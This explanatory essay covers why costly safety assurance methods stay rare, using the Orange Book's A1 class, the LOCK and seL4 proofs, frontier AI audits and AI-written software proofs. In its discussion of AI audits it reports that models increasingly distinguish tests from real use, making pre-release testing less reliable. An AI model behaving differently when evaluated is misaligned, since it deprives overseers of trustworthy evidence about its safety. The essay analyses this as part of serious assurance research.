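# Safety assurance methods that cost too much to apply widely

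## What safety assurance is and how its cost grows with deployment

Safety assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is safe or secure. Engineers do this work on aircraft, medical devices, operating systems and, in recent years, AI models. Their methods range from reading the manual to writing a mathematical proof, and the costs vary widely. Some of the most rigorous methods have stayed rare or vanished, often only partly because of cost, which is the usual explanation. A method with a high total cost can still cost very little per customer, and one that is cheap per use can become enormously expensive over a year. A method that nobody uses may also have had problems besides cost.

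### Assurance and safety features

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the current international vocabulary, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim is a true-or-false statement that some property of the system stays within given limits, under given conditions, for a given time. "In daylight, this car detects a pedestrian at 40 metres at least 999 times in 1,000" comes much closer to meeting this definition than "This car is safe", which is too vague. Evidence for a claim can come from tests, inspections, simulations or audits, and an assurance case is the document that argues from the evidence to the claim. Engineers also use "assurance" to mean the work of producing these grounds for confidence, which is the part that costs money.

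Assurance is different from a safety feature, in the way that a locksmith's report that a lock resists picking for ten minutes is different from the lock. The Common Criteria (2012), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, warns that a product can have every function its buyers required and still contain vulnerabilities that make it ineffective. The requirements may have been wrong, the developers may have made mistakes, or the operators may run a sound product carelessly. Under the standard, more assurance takes more effort, because evaluators cover more of the product, examine it in finer detail, or work more formally. The standard's stated goal is to use the least effort that gives the necessary confidence.

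Redundancy means using more components than the task needs so that the system survives the failure of one. It has traits of both a product feature and an assurance method. A second sensor is a feature because it is hardware, but engineers often buy it because they cannot show that one sensor will never fail. The claim that no single fault will stop the car from sensing its surroundings then depends on the second sensor. Its cost should therefore be counted with those of the assurance methods it replaces.

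### Four ways for a method to become rare

A demanding method may fall out of use, or never come into use, for any of four quite different reasons. The number of certified products would be much the same in each case.

The developer may have stopped using the method without replacing it. The product may be as safe as before, but there is less reason to believe it is.

Or the developer may have diluted it by doing less of the work under the same name. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four assurance levels for independent audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. An audit at the lowest level typically lasts a few weeks, and the auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. An audit at the next level lasts months and rests mainly on evidence the auditors gathered themselves. Brundage and colleagues concede that some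 other industries would not count the lowest level as an audit. It is still an improvement on a company assessing itself. It becomes dilution when a customer who needed the second level receives the first, and both are called an "audit".

A method can also remain in use only in a niche. The Common Criteria (2022) has seven evaluation levels, and the highest, EAL7, is meant for extremely high-risk situations or for assets valuable enough to justify the expense. In practice, it suits only products with a narrow security function that evaluators can analyse formally. Such limited use may be appropriate. Graded assurance, which requires more rigorous assurance where failure would do more harm, deliberately limits the most rigorous methods to certain cases.

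Finally, a cheaper method may have replaced the expensive one. This is progress if the cheaper method supports the same claim, but it often supports a weaker one. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind AI regulation, uses the term "fragile assurance" for informative substitutes that people routinely treat as more conclusive than they are.

### Four kinds of cost

The total cost of an assurance method over a product's life is, to a first approximation,

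C = F + R·r + N·u + Q·q

F is the fixed cost, which the developer pays once per design. For example, an engineer's structural calculations for a standard house can be used for one house or a whole estate. Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, is mostly a fixed cost as long as the program stays the same. The best-known example is the proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel.

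R is the number of releases and r is the cost of assuring each one. Testing each new version of an AI model incurs this cost again, just as a restaurant pays to recheck its dishes for allergens whenever the chef changes the menu.

N is the number of units and u is the cost per unit. For a landlord who must put a smoke alarm in every flat, the thousandth alarm costs about as much as the first.

Q is the number of uses and q is the cost per use. Airport security, for example, scans a passenger's bag on every trip, even if it has scanned the same bag before. Q can rise without any new sales if existing customers use the product more.

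Dividing by N gives the cost per unit: F/N + (R/N)·r + u + (Q/N)·q. As sales grow, the first two terms approach zero, provided that releases grow more slowly than sales. The third term stays constant, and the fourth depends on how much each customer uses the product.

The size of F also depends on when the work begins. According to the Common Criteria, EAL4 is the highest level likely to be economical to retrofit to an existing product line. For EAL5, the standard assumes a product designed for that level from the start, and says the specialist techniques are then likely to add only a modest cost. A developer who decides late may therefore be unable to afford a method that would have been a moderate expense at the design stage.

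### An illustrative break-even

The numbers in this example are invented. A carmaker can reduce a certain risk with either a $10 million proof of its braking software or a second sensor at $200 per car. Suppose, unrealistically, that both remove the same amount of risk and that the software never changes. The two options then cost the same at 50,000 cars ($200 × 50,000 = $10 million).

| Cars built | Proof, total | Proof, per car | Sensors, total | Sensors, per car |
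|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $10 million | $2,000 | $1 million | $200 |
| 50,000 | $10 million | $200 | $10 million | $200 |
| 10 million | $10 million | $1 | $2 billion | $200 |

The $10 million proof is too expensive to justify for a maker of 5,000 sports cars, because it adds $2,000 to the cost of each car. For a maker of ten million cars, the proof adds $1 per car, while the sensors add $200 per car, or $2 billion in total.

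Per-use costs can start much smaller and still grow large. An automated check that costs $0.0001 per request would cost $100,000 a day, or about $36.5 million a year, on an AI service that handles a billion requests a day. Its total cost would exceed that of the proof after 100 days.

### Why scale alone does not sink a method

Per-unit and per-use methods can remain worthwhile however popular a product becomes, because their benefit, which the table leaves out, also grows with deployment. If the second sensor prevents an average of $500 of harm over the life of a car, it is worth its $200 on the ten-millionth car as much as on the first. If b is the harm prevented per unit, the net benefit of a per-unit method is N·(b − u), which stays positive as N grows whenever b exceeds u. Revenue also grows with N. Ten million cars at $30,000 each bring in $300 billion, and the sensors cost two-thirds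 of one per cent of that.

The same reasoning applies to the check on AI requests. At $0.0001 per request, it pays for itself if it prevents one $10,000 harm in every hundred million requests, however quickly the service handles them.

The total cost and benefit of automatic emergency braking both grow with the number of cars that have it. The system is a safety feature, not a form of assurance, but the same arithmetic applies to assurance. In 2024 the US road-safety regulator issued a rule requiring the system on nearly all new cars and light trucks by September 2029. The regulator expects the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Finalizes Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate*. These forecasts and the hardware bill are both large because the rule covers so many cars. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum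 and Brown, 2026) reports that carmakers in April 2026 were still unsure whether, when and in what form the rule would take effect, after further regulatory action, litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration.

If size alone is harmless, something that tends to come with size must do the damage. There are at least four candidates.

Later deployments often have lower stakes and lower prices than early ones. A $200 sensor adds little to the price of a $150,000 driverless taxi that carries passengers at motorway speed. It adds a tenth to the price of a $2,000 delivery robot that travels on the pavement and could do far less harm than the taxi. Here b has fallen but u has not. Leaving the sensor off the delivery robot may well be right. The danger is that the cheaper version becomes the norm and buyers then use it where the stakes are high.

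The formula also treats r, u and q as constants, which is reasonable for sensors but wrong for expert labour. If a review takes a specialist an hour and a firm employs a hundred specialists, it cannot get a 101st review in that hour at the normal price. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the AI economy on this point in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially with computing power, but the cost of verifying the result cannot fall in the same way because it depends on human time and experience. AI also worsens the shortage of experts by taking over the junior work through which future experts would have learned to judge. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes companies that budget for AI coding licences before they budget for the capacity to verify the code, so the bottleneck moves from writing code to reviewing it. According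 to the paper, firms are likely to respond by automating the low-risk checks and saving human attention for the high-risk ones.

How credible the gloomier version is depends on whether verification needs people. When a machine can check the result, as with a mathematical proof, checking can get cheaper as computing does, although someone still has to decide whether the specification was the right one. Catalini and colleagues warn that using one AI system to judge another's work can create false confidence, because the two may share blind spots.

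A third cause is that systems change. A safety claim holds for stated conditions and a stated time, so an update can invalidate it. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. Their rough estimates, which they label as highly uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at the lowest level, $1 million or more for one at the second level, and several million dollars a year for the continuous oversight of the top two levels. A developer could treat a single $1 million audit as a fixed cost, but repeating it for every monthly release would cost $12 million a year. Brundage and colleagues try to avoid this by matching the frequency of each check to how fast its subject changes. They propose yearly or half-yearly checks of a company's governance, a fresh review for each major release, and automated monitoring for behaviour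 that shifts from day to day. This keeps expensive human work out of the terms of the formula that grow fastest. Engineering standards have been slow to cover systems that change this often. The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary excludes services in continuous operation, which include hosted AI models.

The last cause is that whoever pays for the assurance may receive only part of the benefit. Suppose the sensor prevents $500 of harm per car, but $350 of that would have fallen on pedestrians and other drivers who have no claim on the maker. The maker compares the remaining $150 with the sensor's $200 cost and leaves it out, however many cars it sells. Economists call the $350 an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who decide how much to spend on preventing it.

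### Was it the cost?

Even a very expensive method may have been abandoned for reasons other than its cost. It may not have worked, it may have been too slow, or it may have had no buyers. To separate these reasons from cost, it helps to ask who would have used the method if it had been free.

Cost does not explain why assurance is missing if the results would not have supported the safety claim anyway. This may be true of AI. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find limited evidence that current risk-management practices work in the real world. They also report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave so that its developers can fix the faults. A team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low,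 particularly if it had little access or time. More money would buy some of that access and time, but it would not by itself stop a model from recognising a test. Brundage and colleagues judge the highest of the four audit levels infeasible today, so its absence is little evidence of what companies would be willing to pay.

Slowness is harder to separate from cost, because delay costs money and money can sometimes buy speed, as when a developer hires more testers to work in parallel. But some evidence takes time to gather no matter how many people work on it. An audit that takes months cannot keep up with a product that changes every few weeks, whatever the audit costs.

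When a vendor spends money on safety assurance and never earns it back, customers may want the assurance but find it too expensive, or they may see no use for it, perhaps because they cannot tell an assured product from an ordinary one or because they prefer new features. Both cases can look like a cost problem to the vendor, but a lower price helps only in the first. The best evidence that cost was the obstacle is a rise in a method's use after its price fell sharply, or after someone else started paying for it, while little else changed.

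## The highest US government security rating and why vendors stopped seeking it

In the 1980s the US government tried to create a market for highly secure operating systems, and in one case it paid for the assurance work itself. The need for such systems dated from the 1960s, when several people could first share one computer at the same time. If only some users were cleared for Top Secret files, the machine had to stop the others from reading them. Experts who tried to break through the controls of existing machines succeeded every time. In 1972 an Air Force panel estimated that working around these weaknesses cost $100 million a year, as MacKenzie and Pottinger recount in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997).

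The Department of Defense at first paid contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s it switched to a plan in which it would publish criteria, commercial vendors would build to them, and a new centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA) would evaluate the products. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls that drafts of the criteria appeared in blue, white and olive-green covers before the orange one of August 1983. The official title was Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, but most people called it the Orange Book.

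### From D to A1

The book ranked systems in seven classes. The last column of the table shows total completed evaluations for 1984 to 1998, added up from the yearly counts in Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*.

| Class | What it added | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| D | Little or no protection | – |
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | Audit logs, and no leftover data in reused storage | 32 |
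| B1 | Classification labels that the system enforces | 28 |
| B2 | A documented formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A formal design specification, with proof that it fits the model | 4 |

In class C, the owner of a file decides who may read it. From B1 upward, the system enforces security labels regardless of what the owner wants, which engineers call mandatory access control. A program running at the Secret level may read Secret and unclassified files but not Top Secret ones. It also may not write to an unclassified file. Without this rule, a program with a hidden purpose could copy secrets to where an uncleared user could read them.

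A developer who wanted an A1 rating began with a formal model, a mathematical statement of the security policy. The developer then wrote a formal top-level specification, which described exactly what each operation of the security-critical software did, including its error messages. Next, the developer had to show that the specification was consistent with the model, using a verification tool that the NSA's centre had approved. Finally, the developer had to map the specification to the source code, by hand if necessary.

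A1 also required a formal analysis of covert channels, which are ways of passing information that the security model does not cover. Suppose a Top Secret program and an uncleared program can both open the same unclassified file, and the system blocks writing while anyone is reading. The Top Secret program cannot write to the file, but it can open it or leave it alone. The uncleared program keeps trying to write, and each success or failure gives it one binary digit of the secret. Developers could not remove every such channel from a shared machine without slowing it badly, so the book required them to find the channels and determine how much information each could carry.

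The proof covered the design but not the program. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built automated theorem provers, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof" because a program can depart from its verified design. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI defended the choice. He argued that a proof about code is worthless if the specification is wrong, and that by the time anyone had proved a whole system, its vendor would be three or four versions ahead. Early drafts of the book included a class A2, which required proof down to the source code. Specialists could verify only a few lines a day at the time, and the final version left A2 as a direction for future work.

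The authors expected vendors to move up the ratings in stages. A company would have its existing product evaluated at C2, then add labels to reach B1, which staff at the NSA's centre called "mandatory access control training wheels". It would then start on the systems that the Department of Defense really wanted, at B2 and above.

Very few vendors went further. Of the 76 evaluations in Lipner's table, which counts each evaluated version of a product separately, 60 were at C2 or B1. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had completed an evaluation at B2 or above. One was Multics, a time-sharing system that began as a research project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The other was Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor, or SCOMP, which in 1985 became the first system to reach A1. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP and never broke even on it. When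 it moved the system to newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent over B3. Honeywell stopped the formal work and aimed for B3.

### Digital's VAX security kernel

In 1981 Digital Equipment Corporation, a large computer maker, conceived a more ambitious A1 product, a security kernel for its VAX machines. A security kernel is a core of software that checks every program's access to every file, so analysts can concentrate on that core. A feasibility study supported the project in 1982, and a research prototype was running by 1984, but full testing at customers' sites began only in late 1989. By then the kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements, and the formal specification, which would have exceeded 12,000 lines, was still unfinished.

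The tests went very well and the developers believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating, but Digital cancelled it in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the market was too small and that cancelling was better business than "living with an unprofitable offering". Some of his colleagues thought there were enough buyers. Lipner gave the same reason in his later history of the Orange Book, but that isn't independent confirmation because both accounts come from him.

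He also gave more specific reasons. The VAX model that the kernel ran on was near the end of its life, and was slow and expensive compared with Digital's newer machines. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office, and potential customers complained. Export controls on systems rated B3 or A1 would probably have blocked many sales, even to close NATO allies. The kernel was also designed for time-sharing, but computing had largely moved to individual workstations. Digital had plans to fix these problems, but was not convinced that sales would ever cover the cost.

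### What LOCK cost and what its proofs found

The Logical Coprocessing Kernel (LOCK) is the better case for measuring cost because the government paid for it and the developers had to log their hours under audited procedures. The NSA's centre started the project in 1987 to meet or exceed the A1 requirements. Honeywell held the contract until 1989, when it spun off the team as Secure Computing Corporation. By 1992 development had cost about $23 million. Smith (2001) sorted the labour records by task in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*.

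The software took 211,391 hours of labour, excluding programme management and hardware. Ordinary design, coding and unit testing of the security-critical part took 64,448 hours. Writing the formal specifications, proving them and matching them to the code added another 37,581 hours, or 58 per cent, which is roughly twenty person-years. These tasks and separate assurance work on the encryption software added 26 per cent to the labour for the software as a whole. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the NSA guessed that a properly designed system of this kind would probably cost no more than 10 per cent extra.

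The 58 per cent may be too high, because Smith could not divide up system-wide engineering and testing, some of which also served the security-critical part. The figure also leaves out the A1 evaluation, which LOCK never completed. Government reviewers had already read the documents, but an evaluation team might still have demanded costly revisions. Secure Computing, a new and struggling company, could not take that risk. The company instead gave the documents directly to customers, who used them in their own security approvals.

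The formal tasks did find flaws. Smith calculated the share of flaws that each activity uncovered in LOCK's multilevel security, the part that keeps classification levels apart.

| Activity | Share of multilevel flaws found | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|
| System specifications | 21% | 19% |
| Formal design specifications | 25% | 27% |
| Matching specification to code | 18% | 12% |
| Proofs | 25% | 8% |
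| Integration and testing | 11% | 34% |

The three formal activities account for 68 per cent of the flaws found and 47 per cent of the effort. The proofs depend on the specifications, so their low effort per flaw leaves out work that has to be done first. The figures probably understate the value of testing, because the LOCK team gave formal work priority when the two competed for money, and never systematically tested access between levels. When the team later ran such tests on LOCK's successor, they found numerous flaws.

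LOCK's successor, the Standard Mail Guard, passed e-mail between Secret and unclassified networks and went into service in 1994. Over 90 days of its development, the formal assurance team found 39 of about 205 reported flaws, or 19 per cent, although its effort was a third to half the size of the testing effort. Only 12 per cent of the flaws concerned multilevel security. The proofs did not cover the rest, which could still make the system crash or lose mail. LOCK had been too unreliable for serious use, and months of testing made the mail guard dependable.

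The first mail guard also had a less obvious problem. Its job was to move messages between levels, so its software had to bypass the rules that the proofs covered. The proofs remained valid, but Smith admits they were irrelevant to the guard's security until the team wrote a new policy for later releases.

### "C2 by '92" and the Common Criteria

With so few products in the upper classes, the NSA's centre turned to the lower ones. Its new slogan was "C2 by '92", and a 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The push worked, although late. Evaluators completed 30 evaluations in the nine years to 1992 and another 28 in 1994 and 1995. Most vendors put their standard operating systems through C2, so government customers could hardly avoid buying an evaluated one. But no vendor started a new system for B2 or above.

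A C2 rating could still mean little in practice. In 1996, Microsoft Windows NT's C2 rating applied only to machines that had no network connection and had their floppy drives disabled.

Only US vendors could use the NSA's process, so other countries set up their own and vendors had to go through two evaluations. In the late 1990s the Common Criteria replaced both the US process and the foreign ones. The new standard let vendors choose security features and level of assurance separately, which the Orange Book had tied together. European critics had objected that the Orange Book left no room for a simple product with very strong evidence behind it, even though simple products are the easiest to prove secure.

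Early Common Criteria evaluations still relied on extensive design documents. Lipner writes that after independent researchers began publishing security holes in commercial products, it became clear that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". The member countries eventually concluded that the detailed examinations had brought no benefit, and replaced them with narrow lists of security features and tests of whether each feature works. In 2014 the US scheme declared that broad evaluation of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify its cost.

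This is damaging evidence against examining documents, but weak evidence about A1, because hardly any of the products that researchers were attacking had been near that class. High ratings under the Common Criteria have not guaranteed security either. In *SoK*, Patel (2026), a former evaluator, lists critical vulnerabilities in products certified at high assurance levels, and describes a certified PIN-entry device that attackers defeated with a small hole and a paperclip. This is partly because a certificate applies to only one version in one configuration, and the vendor can draw the boundary of the evaluation to exclude the features customers use most.

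The US scheme has since dropped assurance levels, and every product in a category now has to meet the same requirements. Even so, Patel reports that evaluations routinely take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### Why the upper classes stayed empty

Vendors had good reason to complain about the evaluators. A draft of the Orange Book had listed IBM's access-control product RACF as an example of C2, but RACF received only a C1 in its 1984 evaluation, apparently because it did not stop new files from containing old data. By the mid-1980s, evaluators were demanding design documents for C2 and B1 that the book did not clearly require. One entry in the evaluators' and vendors' online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Blacker, a set of network security devices, reached A1 in 1991 after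 five years of evaluation. But many of these complaints were about C2 and B1, the two classes that vendors kept seeking. Slow evaluations with changing requirements made every class less attractive, especially the top one, but they do not explain why demand for it was so weak.

Export controls could help explain why vendors stopped seeking the highest ratings, since the controls applied to B3 and A1 systems. But they cannot explain weak sales within the United States, where the Department of Defense was supposed to be the main customer.

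Cost is a more likely explanation for why vendors stopped seeking the A1 rating. The formal work on LOCK took 37,581 hours regardless of how many systems were sold. Divided among 30 sales, that would have been about 1,250 hours per system, compared with fewer than four if 10,000 had been sold. Low sales therefore made A1 products expensive, and high prices kept sales low. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe this as a vicious circle, in which long development and evaluation also left products out of date by the time customers could buy them.

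But LOCK also comes close to a test of who would use a method if it were free, because the government had paid for the formal work and the system ran at 97 per cent of the speed of an ordinary one on a benchmark. There was still no general market for it, and by 1991 it was, in Smith's words, "a solution looking for a problem". Military offices had bought ordinary PCs, built a separate network for each classification level, and carried disks between them. This was clumsy and risky, but they did not have to buy a multilevel operating system.

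The mandatory controls were a large part of the reason. As early as the Vietnam War, a system called ADEPT-50 gave each new file the highest classification of anything its author had opened in that session, and limited access to people allowed to see everything the author had opened. Schaefer, who worked on the system, recalls that users often could not reopen what they had just written. Later the Naval Research Laboratory found that a military e-mail system with strict mandatory rules was almost unusable. Designers could make such systems workable by exempting trusted programs from the rules, as the mail guard did, but each exemption weakened what the proofs established. Vendors did submit B1 systems, which also had mandatory controls, for evaluation, but Lipner sees little sign that these products spread beyond specialised national security uses.

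The evidence therefore suggests that vendors stopped seeking A1 mainly because they had too few buyers, largely because few people wanted the controls and customers were moving away from shared machines. A cheaper proof would not have given Digital's kernel an Ethernet connection or made its customers want time-sharing. Cost mattered because the market was so small, and it probably determined some narrower decisions, such as whether Secure Computing would pay for an evaluation and whether Honeywell would seek A1 again for a 5 per cent gain.

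### One buyer

The plan depended on commercial customers following the government's lead, but they did not. Banks cared more about unauthorised changes to their data than about disclosure, and had no clearance system for the labels to enforce. *COMMAND* (2022), a paper on security mandates, observes that governments never required consumer products to meet the Common Criteria, which few organisations outside government use.

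That left the government, where the NSA wrote the criteria but other agencies did the purchasing, with their own budgets and deadlines. Vendors told MacKenzie and Pottinger that agencies issued requests for proposals that implied strong security requirements, then waived or weakened those requirements. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system in the mid-1980s, then stopped selling it and gave it to a security consultancy.

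"C2 by '92" succeeded with the same customer because it required much less. Vendors could reach C2 by improving a product they already sold to everyone, so government orders only had to cover the cost of the improvements and the evaluation. An A1 system was a separate product, and government orders had to cover nearly all of its cost. Mandates that bind every seller avoid this difficulty, but the Orange Book did not require anyone to sell or buy an A1 system. Digital worked on its kernel for nine years without knowing whether the agencies that said they needed such a system would buy one.

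## Mathematical proof of software, before and after AI could write the proofs

Class A1, the highest in the Orange Book, required a proof only of a system's design. In 2009 a research team in Sydney finished a proof that covered the code of an operating-system kernel, but it took 20 person-years and few companies did the same. In 2026 AI models began to write millions of lines of such proofs. No other method in this field has become so much cheaper so quickly, so proof is a good test of whether cost was what prevented wider use.

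### How to prove a very small program

A function called max receives two whole numbers, a and b, and returns the larger one. If a > b, one branch returns a; otherwise, the other returns b.

A tester would try a few pairs of numbers and check the results. Two 64-bit numbers can form 2^128 different pairs, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years to test them all, whereas a proof covers every pair at once.

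The work begins with the specification. For a function that should return the larger of two numbers, a and b, a first attempt might be "the result is at least as large as a and at least as large as b". A function that always returned the largest number the machine can store would also satisfy this, so the specification needs a second condition, "the result equals a or b", to leave only one valid answer for each pair.

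The proof has one case for each branch. If a > b, the function returns a, which is at least as large as both numbers and equals one of them. Otherwise, b is at least as large as a, and the function returns b, which also meets both conditions. One of the branches always applies, so the function meets its specification for every pair.

Loops are harder to prove correct. A function that finds the largest number in a list repeats the comparison for each item, and nobody can check lists of every possible length one by one. The proof instead needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. Here the invariant is that the stored number is the largest read so far, so when the list runs out, the stored number is the largest in the list. In an operating system, where hundreds of functions change the same tables in memory, finding the right invariants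 takes a great deal of skill.

The author writes the proof in a formal language such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, and a program called a proof checker accepts each step only if one of a small set of logical rules allows it. If the author wrote that b > a in the second branch of max, the checker would reject the step, because the two numbers might be equal. The checker applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof or how carelessly. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an ideal job for AI language models, since the checker will reject any invalid step they invent and they will have to try again.

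### What the seL4 proof cost

The Sydney team's seL4 is a microkernel, the small part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so a bug there can do unlimited damage. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a proof in layers. The top layer is an abstract specification of what each operation does. The middle layer is a more detailed specification, which the team generated from a working prototype, and the bottom layer is the C code, which programmers wrote by hand to make it fast. The team proved that each layer behaves only in ways the layer above it allows.

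The team later proved that the abstract specification enforces access control and that the compiled machine code matches the C code. The second proof meant that users no longer had to trust the compiler, but they still had to trust the hardware, the code that starts the machine, and some hand-written assembly code.

In 2009 the seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof that it met its specification had 200,000 lines. Martin Kleppmann calculates that each line of code required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work. He guesses that only a few hundred people in the world knew how to write such proofs.

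A second kernel would have cost less, because about 9 of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. The team estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years, plus 2 to design and write the kernel. An ordinary kernel of that size, with no proof, would take 4 person-years according to a standard cost model. The table converts these figures to money at an assumed $200,000 per person-year. The last row is an industry rule of thumb that the team quoted for certification at EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria.

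| Way of building the kernel | Person-years | Cost per line of code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good engineering, no proof | 4 | $90 |
| A repeat of seL4, with proof | 8 | $180 |
| seL4 the first time, with proof and tools | 22 | $510 |
| Conventional high-assurance certification | – | $1,000 or more |

By these figures, proof saved money for anyone who would otherwise have paid for a high-level certificate. But the estimate for repeating the work came from people who wanted others to try it, and it assumed a team with their experience. The certification figure was a rule of thumb, which is weak evidence of the actual cost.

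For everyone else, a proof at least doubled the cost of ordinary engineering. That is affordable for 8,700 lines of code. For a million-line product, it would add $90 million if the effort per line stayed the same, and that effort would probably rise because larger programs have more parts that interact. Kleppmann concludes that, for most systems, bugs were expected to cost less than proving their absence. He adds that users bear much of the cost of bugs, but he thinks proof would have been too expensive even if developers had borne all of it.

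### Why changes cost extra

A proof applies to one exact program. If a programmer changes "a > b" to "a ≥ b" in a max function, the function still works, but the old proof no longer applies and someone has to repair both branches of the proof.

The work of repairing a kernel's proof after a change depends on how many other functions rely on the changed code. The seL4 team once added an operation that ran several existing ones in a batch, which took a day to write and less than a person-week to prove. But proving the change that added interrupts and a new way of managing memory took 1.5 to 2 person-years, about a third of all the proof effort up to then, because the change disturbed invariants throughout the kernel.

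By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, partly because the team kept proving new things. Klein and colleagues knew of no other verified program of that size that anyone had kept up to date as it evolved. A product with 50 changes a year, each as small as the batch operation, would need roughly one full-time proof engineer for as long as it stayed on sale.

### Where proof was worth it before AI

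Proof was used regularly before AI in some areas, including compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code. A compiler bug can put a fault into every program it compiles, so one proof protects many products. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert, a C compiler from 2005, among the first large successes of software proof. CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

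Cryptographic code was even better suited to proof. A cipher is a mathematical formula, so the specification exists before anyone writes the program. The code is short and rarely changes, and the same few routines run on a huge number of devices. Firefox and Python both include verified cryptographic code.

Railways had far fewer copies to spread the cost over. Engineers used a technique called the B method to prove the safety-critical software correct for the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998. A collision could have killed hundreds of people, and the operator would have been held responsible. The main rules, such as never allowing two trains on the same stretch of track, were also easy to state precisely.

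Cloud companies found a cheaper kind of proof. Amazon Web Services uses automatic solvers to determine whether a customer's access settings would let a stranger read the customer's files. The check is narrow enough to run without human help, so Amazon can offer it to every customer.

Most commercial software has none of these advantages. It is large, it changes every week, and nobody has written down exactly what it should do. Better tools helped somewhat, but even Dafny, a programming language that uses solvers to do much of the proving, still requires programmers to supply loop invariants and other hints, which most of them have never learned to write. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a report on early AI assistance, found that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps by itself but needed an expert as a "project manager" for the whole job.

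### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published proofs about existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers 123 open-source libraries, which are shared components that programmers use to build larger products.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source code by fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of random or slightly damaged inputs to see if any make it crash. Each library already had small test programs that pass the fuzzer's input to a particular function. The researchers turned these tests into theorems stating that the program would not crash on any input under 64 megabytes, rather than just the inputs the fuzzer happened to try. Claude wrote the proofs and the Rocq checker accepted or rejected them.

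Claude's no-crash proofs covered 239 fuzz-test entry points and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They ran to about 180 million lines, 900 times the length of the 2009 seL4 proof. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives a figure of about 600,000 lines of proof for one program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction.

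Trying to prove these programs also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. If some input makes a program write past the end of its memory, no valid proof of the theorem exists, and the place where the proof gets stuck points to the fault. One of the bugs was a memory overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude patched the bugs it found, so some theorems cover the repaired code rather than the version in use at the time. Claude could not prove some of the programs, and Anthropic published their specifications for others to try.

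The theorem guarantees only that the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. It applies to programs compiled for RISC-V, a family of chips much less common in servers and PCs than Intel's x86. It does not apply to the same library compiled for x86, because the instructions are different. Each program must run as a single thread, with all its components built in and a fixed amount of memory. The proof relies on a model of how Linux and the chip behave, so it does not rule out faults in real hardware. It also does not cover functions that the fuzz tests never call.

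The price of AI output gives a rough idea of the cost. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released a month earlier, costs $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). At an assumed ten tokens per line, writing out 600,000 lines once would cost $120, and all 180 million lines would cost $36,000. The actual cost was probably much higher, because a model also has to read the code, reason about it and discard failed attempts. But even a hundred times $36,000 is $3.6 million, less than the $4 million that seL4's 20 person-years would cost at $200,000 each.

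This comparison overstates the AI's achievement. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires. The October proofs show only that programs do not crash, so a version of max that returned the smaller number would still pass.

AI prices are also still falling. Anthropic charges 20 per cent less per token for Opus 5.5 than for Opus 5, and says that typical work costs about 40 per cent less because the new model needs fewer tokens. Lower prices matter most for software that changes often, because its proofs need repeated repair. If a model can repair a proof overnight for a few hundred dollars, the work no longer needs a permanent member of staff.

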